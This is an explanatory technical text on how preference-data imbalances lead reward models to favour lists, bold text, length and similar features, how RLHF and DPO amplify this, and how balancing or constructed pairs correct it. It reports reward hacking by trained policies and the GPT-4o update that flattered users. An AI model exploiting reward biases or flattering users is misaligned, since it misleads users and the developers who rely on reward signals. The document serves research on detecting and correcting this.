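A policy that uses lists in 20% of its answers has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, of using one. The bonus that fits the list imbalance in Skywork is 0.64. With β at 0.5, this bonus multiplies the odds by exp(0.64/0.5), about 3.6, which raises them to 0.90 and the share of lists to 47%. With β at 0.1, it multiplies the odds by exp(0.64/0.1), about 600, and the share rises to 99%. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a pattern that initially appears in 1% of answers.

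| β | Factor exp(0.64/β) | Pattern that starts at 20% | Pattern that starts at 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.9 | 32% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 47% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 602 | 99% | 86% |

In 65.5% of Skywork's discordant pairs, the chosen response was the one with the list, but a policy trained with a weak penalty would use lists almost every time.

The calculation assumes that lists and plain answers are equally good, that the bonus is constant and that the policy has reached the optimum. If plain answers score 0.3 points higher on content, the net bonus for a list falls to 0.34, and the share of lists at β = 0.1 is 88% instead of 99%. Lists still become more common whenever the bonus exceeds the loss in quality. With a real reward model, the bonus probably varies between prompts, and training usually stops short of the optimum, which algorithms like PPO only approximate.

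How the 20% is spread over prompts also matters. A policy that always used lists on a fifth of its prompts and never on the rest would not change, because the formula can only reweight responses that the policy already writes. More generally, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in a yes-or-no feature's probability on a given prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the old probability.

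The effect of a given β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. A developer who halves all the scores, perhaps to stabilize training, halves both the bonus for lists and the reward for good advice.

### Why patterns come before quality

The reference model already writes some lists, so the KL penalty for always writing one is small. The policy can use a list every time with the least KL divergence by keeping the reference model's answers that have one and dropping the others. If 20% of answers have lists, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.2), or 1.6. At β = 0.1 that is a penalty of 0.16 points, while the policy gains the 0.64 bonus on the 80% of answers that lacked a list, or 0.51 points on average. Including a useful fact every time, when it appears in only one answer in a thousand,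 would carry a penalty of 0.69 points.

Sampling also gives lists an advantage. In a group of four answers to the sleep question, there is a 59% chance that some have lists and some don't, so the reward model's preference for lists can affect the update. If only one answer in a hundred mentions morning light, the chance that a group contains such an answer is about 4%. Learning to mention morning light also helps only with questions about sleep, whereas the reward model scores lists higher on questions about tax and cooking too. Thousands of prompts therefore push the policy towards using lists, while only a handful reinforce any given fact.

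Zhang and colleagues also hold that formatting is easier to change than content. Quality can still improve, but early in training the policy can gain more reward, and gain it more easily, from patterns than from quality.

### Four ways of using the same bias

Best-of-n exploits a biased reward model the least, because it can only pick from answers the policy already generates. If 0.37% of a policy's answers contain bold text, the best of 16 will contain it at most 6% of the time, however highly the reward model scores it.

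Zhang and colleagues tested best-of-n with the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, which already used a lot of formatting. They ranked its answers with the reward models from their planting experiment. The reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs preferred bold text in 83% of matched pairs and lists in 80%. With this model, as n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

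To compare training methods, the researchers switched to a version of Llama 3 8B that had only had supervised fine-tuning and rarely used bold text. Offline DPO, online iterative DPO and PPO all used the reward model with both planted biases and 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote five answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best and worst, and the policy trained on those pairs. Online iterative DPO split the prompts into three rounds of 20,000, and the latest policy wrote the answers for each round. In PPO, the reward model scored fresh answers throughout training.

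The table shows how often the finished policies used each pattern. The win rate is the length-corrected score from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a reference model. Other teams trained the two public models in the last rows from the same starting point, using reward models trained on more preference data and no planted pairs.

| Policy | Bold | Lists | AlpacaEval win rate |
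| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Online iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Public model, iterative DPO | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| Public model, PPO | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Bold text becomes far more common under the online methods. For lists, PPO ends up only two points above offline DPO, which could easily be chance. Heavy use of bold text can also arise without a planted bias, since one public model uses it in 41.5% of its answers.

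The rising win rates are poor evidence that the answers improved, because GPT-4 strongly favoured bold text in the matched pairs and the correction for length doesn't remove that preference. Accuracy on GSM8K's maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5% with iterative DPO and fell to 73.6% with PPO.

### Why the online methods went further

Zhang and colleagues explain the gap by saying that online methods keep exploring and so find more of the reward model's biases. This could happen because a policy that uses a pattern more often gives the reward model more chances to reinforce it. By a rough calculation, when 0.37% of answers contain bold text, fewer than 2% of prompts will have a bold answer among the five samples, so at most about 1,100 of offline DPO's 60,000 pairs are informative about bold text. After one round of iterative DPO, the policy was about as biased as the finished offline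 policy. If it used bold text in 4.2% of its answers, the second round would contain up to 3,900 informative pairs from only 20,000 prompts.

Offline DPO could learn the preference for lists straight away. Lists appeared in 27% of sampled answers, so nearly four in five prompts already had answers both with and without them among the five samples. This would explain why online training made a much bigger difference for bold text than for lists.

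However, the methods also differed in how closely they kept the policy to its starting point. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model with the latest policy in each round of iterative DPO. Three rounds, each trained to its optimum, would multiply the odds of a pattern by exp(w/β) three times. In the earlier example with β at 0.5, lists would rise from 20% to 47%, then 76%, then 92%. PPO kept its reference but started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Some of the extra formatting may come from these looser limits rather than from fresh samples, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

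### Growth without a planted preference

In a separate offline DPO experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from the instruction-tuned Llama and compared four reward models. All four led the policy to use more bold text and lists, including the one trained on data without either. The researchers conclude that removing a pattern from the training data isn't enough to remove the bias.

On matched pairs, this reward model preferred the response with bold text 57.5% of the time, which could explain an increase in bold text. It preferred the response with a list only 51% of the time, which is essentially no preference, yet lists still became more common.

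The result by Shapira and colleagues offers an explanation. They prove that a feature becomes more common exactly when it has a positive covariance with exp(reward/β) under the old policy. The feature itself doesn't have to affect the reward. If Llama tends to use lists in its longer or more thorough answers, and the reward model scores those answers higher for their length or thoroughness, lists will become more common too. A matched pair can't reveal this because its two responses differ only in the list.

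The growth in lists under this reward model may not be reward hacking. It could be a side effect of the policy writing more thorough answers, which would be an improvement, or of the policy exploiting a length bias by writing answers that are only longer. The number of lists alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Because of the exponential, a policy can also use a pattern more often even though the pattern scores worse on average. Suppose all plain answers score 0, while a fifth of answers with a list score +1 and the rest score −0.5. Lists then average 0.2 points lower than plain answers. With β at 2, the odds of a list fall by about 5%, but with β at 0.5 they rise by 77%, because the few high-scoring lists dominate. A developer who checks only average scores could wrongly expect lists to become rarer.

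### How much of PPO's gain was length

In the best-known measurement of this kind of exploitation, from 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on the three datasets described under length bias. They then measured how much of the increase in reward came from longer outputs. To do this, they sorted the outputs from before and after training by length into bins 20 tokens wide. Length couldn't explain a rise in reward within a bin, so they attributed only the rest of the increase to the shift towards longer outputs.

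Another experiment replaced the learned reward model in PPO with a reward that depended only on how close the output was to a target length. Language models, used in place of human judges, then compared the trained model's outputs with the starting model's.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain from longer outputs | Win rate, standard PPO | Win rate, length-only reward |
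| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, PPO more than doubled answer length, and almost all of the reward gain came from that increase. Length accounted for a smaller share of the gain on Stack, perhaps because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit.

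The 98% can include reward for useful content as well as for padding, because the binning counts the reward for an extra useful fact in a longer answer as a gain from length. On WebGPT and Stack, the outputs from before and after training also overlapped very little in length, which left few answers to compare within a bin. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a KL penalty three times as strong, and the shares attributed to length were 85%, 44% and 81%.

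The stronger penalty reduced length growth on WebGPT, where answers averaged 120 tokens instead of 230, but made almost no difference to length on the other two datasets. It also lowered the reward and the win rate on all three, as expected of a penalty that applies to every kind of change.

Training on a length-only reward, which just counts tokens, gave results within a couple of points of training on a reward model learned from thousands of human judgements. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this, because taking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer answers on WebGPT than training on the length-only reward did (141 tokens against 118), yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with real description. Consistent with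 this, removing the penalty lowered the win rate for the length-only reward to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD, though the rate hardly changed on Stack.

These reward models tracked length much more closely than recent ones do, so the shares shouldn't be applied to current training. More recently, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO against the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model, using a β of only 0.02 and running 600 steps with each of four random seeds. Without any length correction, answers averaged 204 tokens, and the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy on factual questions were the same as before training. However, Lamparth and colleagues designed the runs to study length penalties, not to divide the reward gain as Singhal and colleagues did.

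### Cases from developers

Developers have reported similar problems in their own models, with varying amounts of evidence about the cause.

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the company MiniMax trained a reasoning model of the same name. For open-ended tasks, a generative reward model compared each answer with a reference answer and returned −1, 0 or 1. The team found that the reward model preferred longer answers regardless of the quality of the reasoning. They had tried to prevent this by varying the length, source and quality of the reward model's training data, adding adversarial examples and changing its architecture, but these measures "frequently failed to prevent length bias during RL training".

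One possible reason is that the policy's answers became unlike anything in the reward model's training data, though MiniMax doesn't test this. The team instead began watching for answers that got longer without becoming more successful, and recalibrated the reward model whenever it found them. MiniMax gives no figures for the size of the bias or the effect of the remedy. It also doesn't trace the bias to an imbalance in preference pairs, so the case confirms that length bias can reappear during training but provides little evidence of where it came from.

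OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is an example a little closer to preference data. The company released it in late April 2025 and began to roll it back within days, because the model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed this behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

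A modest change in the mix of reward signals can reverse the direction of training, even if no single signal becomes more biased. If the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and user ratings add 0.2, the net effect is −0.1. By the odds formula, training at β = 0.1 then cuts the odds of flattery by almost two-thirds. Halving the weight of the main signal changes the net effect to +0.05, which raises the odds by 65%.

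OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. It published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Users give thumbs-up ratings to single responses, so these ratings aren't preference pairs in the sense used here, but they can have the same imbalance if people reward agreement. OpenAI didn't catch the problem in its tests before release. It had no evaluation for sycophancy at that stage, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

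In the best-documented case, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. OpenAI noticed the habit after releasing GPT-5.1, when use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. It later found that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

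OpenAI then compared outputs for the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. That is strong evidence that this signal reinforced the habit, but not that it rewarded the word "goblin" itself. Outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. OpenAI doesn't trace the preference back to preference pairs or anything else the signal was built from.

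The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy prompt, where the reward had never applied, and mentions of goblins rose there by nearly the same proportion as with the prompt. OpenAI found creature words in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, and describes a loop in which a model's rewarded outputs become training data for later models. A KL penalty offers little protection against this loop, because the next policy starts from a reference model that already has the habit. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before it found the cause. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model not to talk about goblins.

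## Balancing the pairs already collected

The easiest way to correct an imbalance is to reweight the existing preference pairs until the feature in question no longer predicts which response is chosen. This requires no new responses or labels.

The developer first picks a feature that a program can measure and that shouldn't affect the reward by itself. Length and bold text are easy to measure. An agreeable tone is harder to measure because another model has to detect it, and any mistakes that model makes carry over into the balancing.

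The next step is to count the discordant pairs in each direction. In the invented list example from earlier, the response with the list won 262 of these pairs and lost 138. With length, the size of the difference matters as well as the direction. Suppose the longer response is 200 tokens longer in each of the 400 pairs it wins and 20 tokens longer in each of the 400 pairs it loses. The counts are equal, but at the start of training each win raises a per-token bonus ten times as much as each loss lowers it.

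### Equalising the slots

For a pairwise judge, it makes sense to balance the slots first, because this can be done without discarding any data. The developer swaps the two responses in some of the pairs and changes the label to match. If a coin toss decides the order of each of 1,000 pairs, the share of chosen responses in slot A will typically be within about 1.6 percentage points of 50%. Showing every pair in both orders makes the split exactly 50/50, overall and within every kind of prompt, but doubles the training text.

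Alternating slots in a fixed rotation is riskier than assigning them at random. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) describes a rotation error in an evaluation set of 880 items, which tests whether judges give the same verdict under reworded instructions. The code rotated through the instruction wordings while the items alternated between correct and incorrect answers. The two cycles ran in step, so the wording revealed whether the answer was correct. A developer who alternates slots in a file that already alternates between two sources could make the same mistake.

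In an earlier version of the set, the correct response always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score. The current version shows each pairwise item in both orders, so such a judge scores 50%.

Swapping can't repair labels that a judge with position bias has already assigned.

### Dropping pairs or weighting them

Suppose the longer response is the chosen one in 600 of 1,000 pairs. If nothing else distinguishes the responses, the earlier formula gives a length bonus of ln(600/400), or about 0.41. The developer can bring the bonus to zero by dropping 200 of those 600 pairs at random, which leaves 400 pairs where the longer response was chosen and 400 where the shorter one was.

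Alternatively, the developer can keep all 1,000 pairs and multiply the loss on each of the 600 by two thirds:

total loss = (2/3) × loss on the 600 pairs + loss on the 400 pairs

The 600 pairs now count as 400, so the bonus is again zero. Weighting keeps more information than dropping pairs, with an effective sample size of 960 compared with 800. Effective sample size is usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. A third option is to show 200 of the 400 pairs twice, although the model may memorise the repeated ones.

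All three methods can overcorrect. Dropping a third of the longer response's wins at random cuts its odds of winning by a third, regardless of content, which subtracts 0.41 from the length bonus on the reward scale. If the reward model had learned a bonus of 0.41 because it couldn't judge content, balancing reduces the bonus to zero, as intended. But if the model could judge content and longer responses won only because they were better, its length bonus was already zero, so balancing teaches it a penalty of 0.41 for being longer.

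In practice, the result will probably fall between these two cases. An even split is only a stand-in for the real goal, which Fein and colleagues define for maths answers as length making no difference to reward when correctness stays the same. An even split matches that goal if the longer responses were no better on average. If they were better, they should be preferred in more than 50% of pairs, but the labels alone don't show how many more.

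### When an even total hides an imbalance

Suppose 1,000 pairs contain 500 about coding and 500 from casual chat.

| Kind of prompt | Longer response chosen | Shorter response chosen | Length bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 400 | 100 | +1.39 |
| Chat | 100 | 400 | −1.39 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 0 |

A developer who checked only the bottom row would miss the imbalance, because the total is even. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn to favour long answers to coding questions and short answers in chat. This rule is right on 80% of the pairs without taking quality into account. A policy trained against this reward model would pad its coding answers and cut its chat answers short.

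Balancing each kind of prompt separately fixes this but leaves much less data. Dropping 300 coding pairs and 300 chat pairs leaves only 400 of the original 1,000. An alternative is to keep every pair and give a weight of one quarter to all pairs in the groups those 600 would be dropped from, which gives an effective size of 640. Splitting the prompts further, into Python and JavaScript or advice and small talk, would find more hidden imbalances but leave fewer pairs in each group. Eventually some groups would have no pairs in one direction, and neither dropping nor weighting can balance those.

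It is also possible that people want long coding answers and short chat replies. Balancing each group would then remove a preference the reward model should learn. The same could happen with the length-sensitive prompts discussed under length bias.

### Results from balancing length

In 2023, Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length difference, in steps of 10 tokens. For example, if the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in more pairs than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs from the larger group until the two groups were the same size. Bu and colleagues later used the same procedure on WebGPT as a comparison for their own method.

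The table shows both sets of results. The two studies calculate the correlation differently, so the figures are best compared within a row. The last column gives the policy's average output length before reinforcement learning, after training against the uncorrected reward model, and after training against the balanced one.

| Study and dataset | Accuracy before and after balancing | Reward–length correlation before and after | Output length in tokens |
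| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singhal, WebGPT | 61.5%, 52.6% | 0.72, −0.13 | 100, 230, not reported |
| Singhal, Stack | 70%, 61.9% | 0.55, −0.09 | 203, 257, 148 |
| Singhal, RLCD | 80%, 73.1% | 0.67, 0.62 | 59, 94, 82 |
| Bu, WebGPT | 62.2%, 59.1% | 0.51, −0.11 | 198, 261, 125 |

Balancing the pairs lowered accuracy every time. Part of this loss is unavoidable, because the test pairs still favour longer responses and the balanced model can no longer use length to predict which response is preferred. On Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT data, always picking the longer response would be right 55.7% of the time, more often than the balanced reward model, which may have learned very little about quality.

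Three of the four correlations ended up slightly below zero, and in two cases the policy wrote shorter answers than it had before reinforcement learning. Balancing may have turned a length bonus into a small penalty, which would explain both results, but neither study tests this.

On Stack, language models judging in place of humans preferred the policy trained on balanced data to the standard one 57% of the time, even though its answers were more than 40% shorter. Any preference for length among the judges would have worked against this result. In Bu and colleagues' experiment on WebGPT, GPT-4o preferred the balanced policy in 25% of comparisons and the uncorrected one in 45%. The results may differ because WebGPT's open-ended questions need fuller answers than Stack's technical ones, but the two experiments also used different judges and base models.

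On RLCD, the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign that some length bias is harder to remove, perhaps because of the easy pairs described earlier. A hidden imbalance between types of prompts could have the same effect. Real differences in quality could too, since RLCD's rejected responses tend to be worse and shorter.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a similar case. The scores of a standard reward model trained on the later version of Skywork had a correlation of 0.53 with response length on the benchmark RM-Bench, although the training data reportedly showed no explicit preference for length. The paper concludes that the standard loss is itself prone to picking up such patterns. But differences between prompts or in response quality could also contribute, and the paper's correction only lowered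 the correlation to 0.47.

Bu and colleagues' error rates show where the accuracy went.

| Reward model | Errors when the longer response was chosen | Errors when the shorter response was chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced | 44.3% | 37.2% |

They describe the first column as failures on length-sensitive prompts and conclude that balancing overcorrects, but they sorted the pairs only by whether the longer or shorter response won. If the two kinds of pair were equally common in the test, the balanced model would be right on 59.2% and the uncorrected one on 58.2%. The balanced model has lower overall accuracy only because longer responses win more often in the test data. However, its errors do favour shorter responses.

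The drop in accuracy from balancing also varied with the test data. Accuracy barely changed on a subset of Anthropic's HH data, from 63.4% without balancing to 63.3% with it, but fell from 60.7% to 54.2% on Stack.

### Balancing part of the way

A developer who thinks that longer responses deserve some of their wins can stop short of an even split. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, use a sampling rule that allows this. They train small reward models, each on one aspect of quality, and use them to select the pairs on which to train a policy with DPO. A length bias in the small models would distort the selection, so they adjust how often each kind of pair appears in the training sample:

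new share of pairs with the longer response chosen = exp(f₊/τ) / (exp(f₊/τ) + exp(f₋/τ))

Here f₊ is the original share of pairs in which the chosen response is at least as long as the rejected one, f₋ is the share of the remaining pairs, and τ is a setting called the balance temperature. With an original split of 60% to 40%, a τ of 1 gives 55% to 45%, which removes about half of the length bonus. A τ of 5 gives 51% to 49%. A τ below about 0.5 makes the imbalance worse, and at 0.1 the split becomes 88% to 12%.

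The rule depends only on which response is longer, so it can leave an imbalance in the size of the differences. The researchers also add a per-token length penalty to the loss. Removing the balanced sampling and the penalty together made the selected data less useful, but that result doesn't show how much the sampling contributed. Setting only the penalty to zero also hurt the results, so the sampling doesn't seem to have been enough by itself.

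### Deleting every pair with the feature

Deletion is cruder and removes far more data than necessary. In the invented list example, deleting every pair in which either response has a list would leave 300 of 1,000 pairs. Dropping only the discordant pairs would leave 600, and balancing them at 138 each way would leave 876. Deleting the 300 pairs in which both responses have lists does not reduce the bias.

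Zhang and colleagues, who ran the planting experiment described earlier, tried deleting every UltraFeedback pair with bold text or a list in either response, which removed 57% of their data. Lists must account for most of that loss, since they were roughly 20 times as common as bold text. Deleting the pairs that contain a rare pattern would lose little if the pattern carries no information.

The table compares the resulting reward model with two trained on all the pairs. The first two results columns show how often each model preferred a response with the pattern to an otherwise identical one without it. The rest show accuracy on the four categories of RewardBench.

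| Training | Bold | Lists | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs, no correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Pairs with bold or lists deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| All pairs, separate output for formatting | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

Deletion brought both preferences close to 50%, but accuracy fell by 3.7 to 7.6 points in every category. Losing a formatting shortcut probably doesn't explain the drop, because the researchers had removed the test pairs in which only one response used bold text or a list.

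Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. They report no control trained on a random 43% of the pairs, which would test this directly. The deleted pairs weren't a random sample and probably included many prompts that call for steps or comparisons, so losing those prompts in particular may have hurt the model's performance.

The model in the last row was trained on all the pairs and had separate outputs for quality and formatting, as ODIN does for length. It showed almost as little preference for either pattern and lost hardly any accuracy, so removing the bias doesn't have to make a reward model worse. But the training method differed as well as the amount of data, so this comparison can't replace the missing control.

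Deletion also leaves the reward model with no evidence about the feature, so a few biased pairs added later can have a large effect, as in the planting experiment.

### Balancing length can unbalance something else

The choice of which pairs to drop can create a second imbalance. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that the longer response had won roughly 70% of the usable comparisons in the part of their evaluation set that comes from people's votes on MT-Bench answers. They dropped pairs the longer response had won until they had as many of those as pairs the shorter response had won.

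In an early version, they chose which comparisons to cut by the margin of the annotators' vote. This matched the groups on length but not on how much the annotators had agreed. Only 16% of the comparisons where the longer response won were unanimous, against 54% in the other group. A judge that was good at predicting close votes would have done better on the first group, and so would have seemed to favour longer responses.

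The same mistake could bias a reward model during training. If a developer keeps mostly close calls among the pairs the longer response won, but leaves in clear decisions among the pairs it lost, the labels are noisier for the wins than for the losses. A developer might also do the reverse and keep only the clearest wins, believing they are the best data. Removing pairs at random avoids adding such a difference, although it preserves any that already existed.

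Bellibatlu and colleagues repaired the set by balancing length within smaller groups. They grouped the comparisons by margin and total number of votes, and counted the shorter response's wins in each group. They then kept the same number of the longer response's wins from each group. The final set has 65 comparisons on each side, 49 of them unanimous, and the average margins are almost identical. Balancing length removed 102 of the 232 comparisons that had passed the other filters.

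A developer could do the same with training pairs, matching them on the rating gap, the source of the label or the model that wrote each response. But every extra variable makes the groups smaller, so it isn't possible to match on everything.

Bellibatlu and colleagues checked their set for remaining imbalances by scoring it with simple rules that involve no judgement. Always picking the longer response was right 50.8% of the time. In the part of the set about search results, picking the passage that shared more words with the query was right 54.0% of the time, which could be chance. A developer can run the same rules on training pairs, but needs to do so separately for each kind of prompt. On the coding and chat pairs above, picking the longer response would be right 80% of the time on one half and 20% on the other, which averages to 50% overall.

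## Adding constructed pairs that separate the feature from the preference

Balancing and deletion lose information because they drop pairs or give them less weight. A developer can instead keep every pair and add new ones in which the feature doesn't go with the preference. A new pair may have the feature in the rejected response, or its two responses may match on the feature and differ only in content.

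Here is an invented example for jargon, based on the question about sleep quality.

| | Chosen response | Rejected response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | Keep a regular bedtime and avoid caffeine after lunch. | Try to relax more in the evening. |
| Constructed pair | Keep a regular bedtime and avoid caffeine after lunch. | Endeavour to downregulate sympathetic arousal during the pre-sleep interval. |

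The rejected response gives the same advice as before, with only the vocabulary changed. Training on this pair should reduce any bonus the reward model gives for jargon.

A constructed pair pushes the bonus down less when the chosen response already scores higher for its content. Suppose the bonus is 0.64. If the two responses are otherwise equally good, the pair pushes the bonus down with strength σ(0.64), or 0.65. If the chosen response already scores 2 points higher for its content, the strength is only σ(0.64 − 2), or 0.20. Constructed pairs therefore lower the bonus most when the rejected response is nearly as good as the chosen one, which is also when the label is most likely to be wrong.

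### Borrowing responses from other prompts

The easiest way to get new pairs is to build them from the existing dataset. Liu and colleagues do this by moving responses between prompts, a method they call RRM (robust reward model). They base the method on their causal account of artifacts that don't depend on the prompt.

Shuffling the dataset twice matches each pair with two others at random. If the sleep pair is matched with pairs about tax and pasta, the sleep prompt has six responses, two of its own and four from the other pairs. These six responses form 15 possible pairs.

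| Pair shown under the sleep prompt | Number | Label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both sleep answers | 1 | Same as before |
| One sleep answer and one borrowed answer | 8 | Sleep answer chosen |
| Two borrowed answers | 6 | Tie |

Even the rejected sleep answer is preferred to the borrowed ones, assuming it is still an acceptable answer. The target probability for a tie is 0.5.

The borrowed answers come from the same dataset as the sleep answers, so across the whole dataset, the winner in the eight mixed pairs is longer about as often as it is shorter. The same is true of bold text, jargon and any other feature that doesn't depend on the prompt, even if nobody has identified it beforehand. If the longer response wins 60% of the original pairs, adding eight balanced pairs for each one brings the figure down to about 51%. The ties instead push any length bonus or penalty towards zero, so they can't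 turn a bonus into a penalty.

The mixed pairs are too easy. A reward model can get them right by checking the topic, and once it does, they barely affect the length bonus. Liu and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary reward model, ran it on a random half of the new pairs, and kept only those where its probability was off by at least 0.2. Together with about 700,000 original pairs, these made a training set of 2.4 million, so the filter kept roughly a third of the new pairs it checked. The filter probably strengthens the correction too, since a model with length bias makes more of its mistakes where the borrowed answer is the longer one. In the final set, the chosen responses were shorter on average than the rejected ones.

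Both reward models are pairwise judges built on Gemma 2 9B. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pairs | 97.8% | 51.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 80.6% |
| RRM | 96.5% | 65.6% | 83.9% | 90.6% | 84.2% |

Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in maths and coding. That would explain why the reasoning score didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points.

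They then used the reward models to select best-of-n responses from a policy, also Gemma 2 9B, and to label pairs for training that policy with DPO. The win rates come from AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Length-corrected win rate | Plain win rate | Average characters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 64, original pairs | 40.5% | 57.6% | 2,992 |
| Best of 64, RRM | 62.8% | 63.0% | 1,770 |
| DPO, original pairs | 33.5% | 41.1% | 2,416 |
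| DPO, ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 1,559 |
| DPO, RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 1,723 |
| DPO, RRM without ties | 51.7% | 43.2% | 1,722 |

With DPO, the RRM policy's answers were 29% shorter, and its plain win rate was two points higher. Most of the 19-point gain in the length-corrected score therefore comes from doing about as well in fewer words, which is what a length correction should achieve. Its MT-Bench score rose from 7.27 to 8.31 out of 10.

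The ties seem to have contributed almost nothing. Liu and colleagues report a slight benefit, but the MT-Bench score was higher without ties, at 8.44. The comparison between RRM and the ordinary model also doesn't control for the amount of training. RRM saw more than three times as many examples, which could explain some of the gain.

Liu and colleagues got more direct evidence by planting an artifact. They added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training an RRM and an ordinary reward model. They then put the same phrase in front of a random subset of the policy's answers and ran best-of-n with each reward model. The RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did.

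### Writing new rejected responses

When the feature can be named, a language model can write it into the rejected response. For each of their five features, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, then had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. How this works for length isn't clear, because they count the longer response in any pair as having the feature. They made 500 to 1,000 pairs per feature, added 250 examples from Chatbot Arena for structure and for jargon, and fine-tuned their existing reward models on the resulting data.

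The table shows the changes in percentage points on the counterfactual test pairs. Miscalibration again means disagreement with the human majority.

| Feature | Change in how often models choose it | Change in miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. One model fine-tuned on 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness did almost as well on all three, but its RewardBench score fell by about 0.9 points. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a policy against any of these models.

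For length, the models' overall rate fell from 60.1% to about 45%, much closer to people's 33.7%, but the models agreed with people on only a few more pairs. This is probably because the human judges had low agreement with one another on length.

Zhou and colleagues make the rejected response harder to recognize as worse. They have GPT-4o replace it with a new answer that looks sound but contains subtle errors and displays one of the biases in JudgeBiasBench, such as a confident tone. GPT-4o then checks that the chosen response is still better. For position and context biases, they change the order of the responses or the text around them.

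A scalar model trains on the chosen response, the original rejected response and the new ones together:

loss = −log [ exp(s(chosen)/τ) / sum of exp(s/τ) over all the responses ]

Here s is the score and τ is a temperature. With one rejected response and τ = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose the chosen response scores 2, the original rejected response 1, and a confident wrong answer 2.5. With τ = 1, the loss pushes the confident wrong answer down with strength 0.55 and the original rejected response with strength 0.12, so training concentrates on the bad response with the highest score. A generative judge first learns from reasoning written by GPT-4o, with 100 examples per bias type, and then trains with GRPO, where it is rewarded for correct verdicts.

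The bias sensitivity rate is the share of correct verdicts that a cue overturns.

| Judge | Training pairs | Bias sensitivity rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% |
| Generative, Qwen2.5 7B | With constructed pairs | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 33.3% | 89.9% | 60.9% |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5 7B | With constructed pairs | 12.2% | 90.6% | 58.3% |
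| Scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 31.2% | 89.4% | 60.6% |
| Scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | With constructed pairs | 9.3% | 89.9% | 56.6% |

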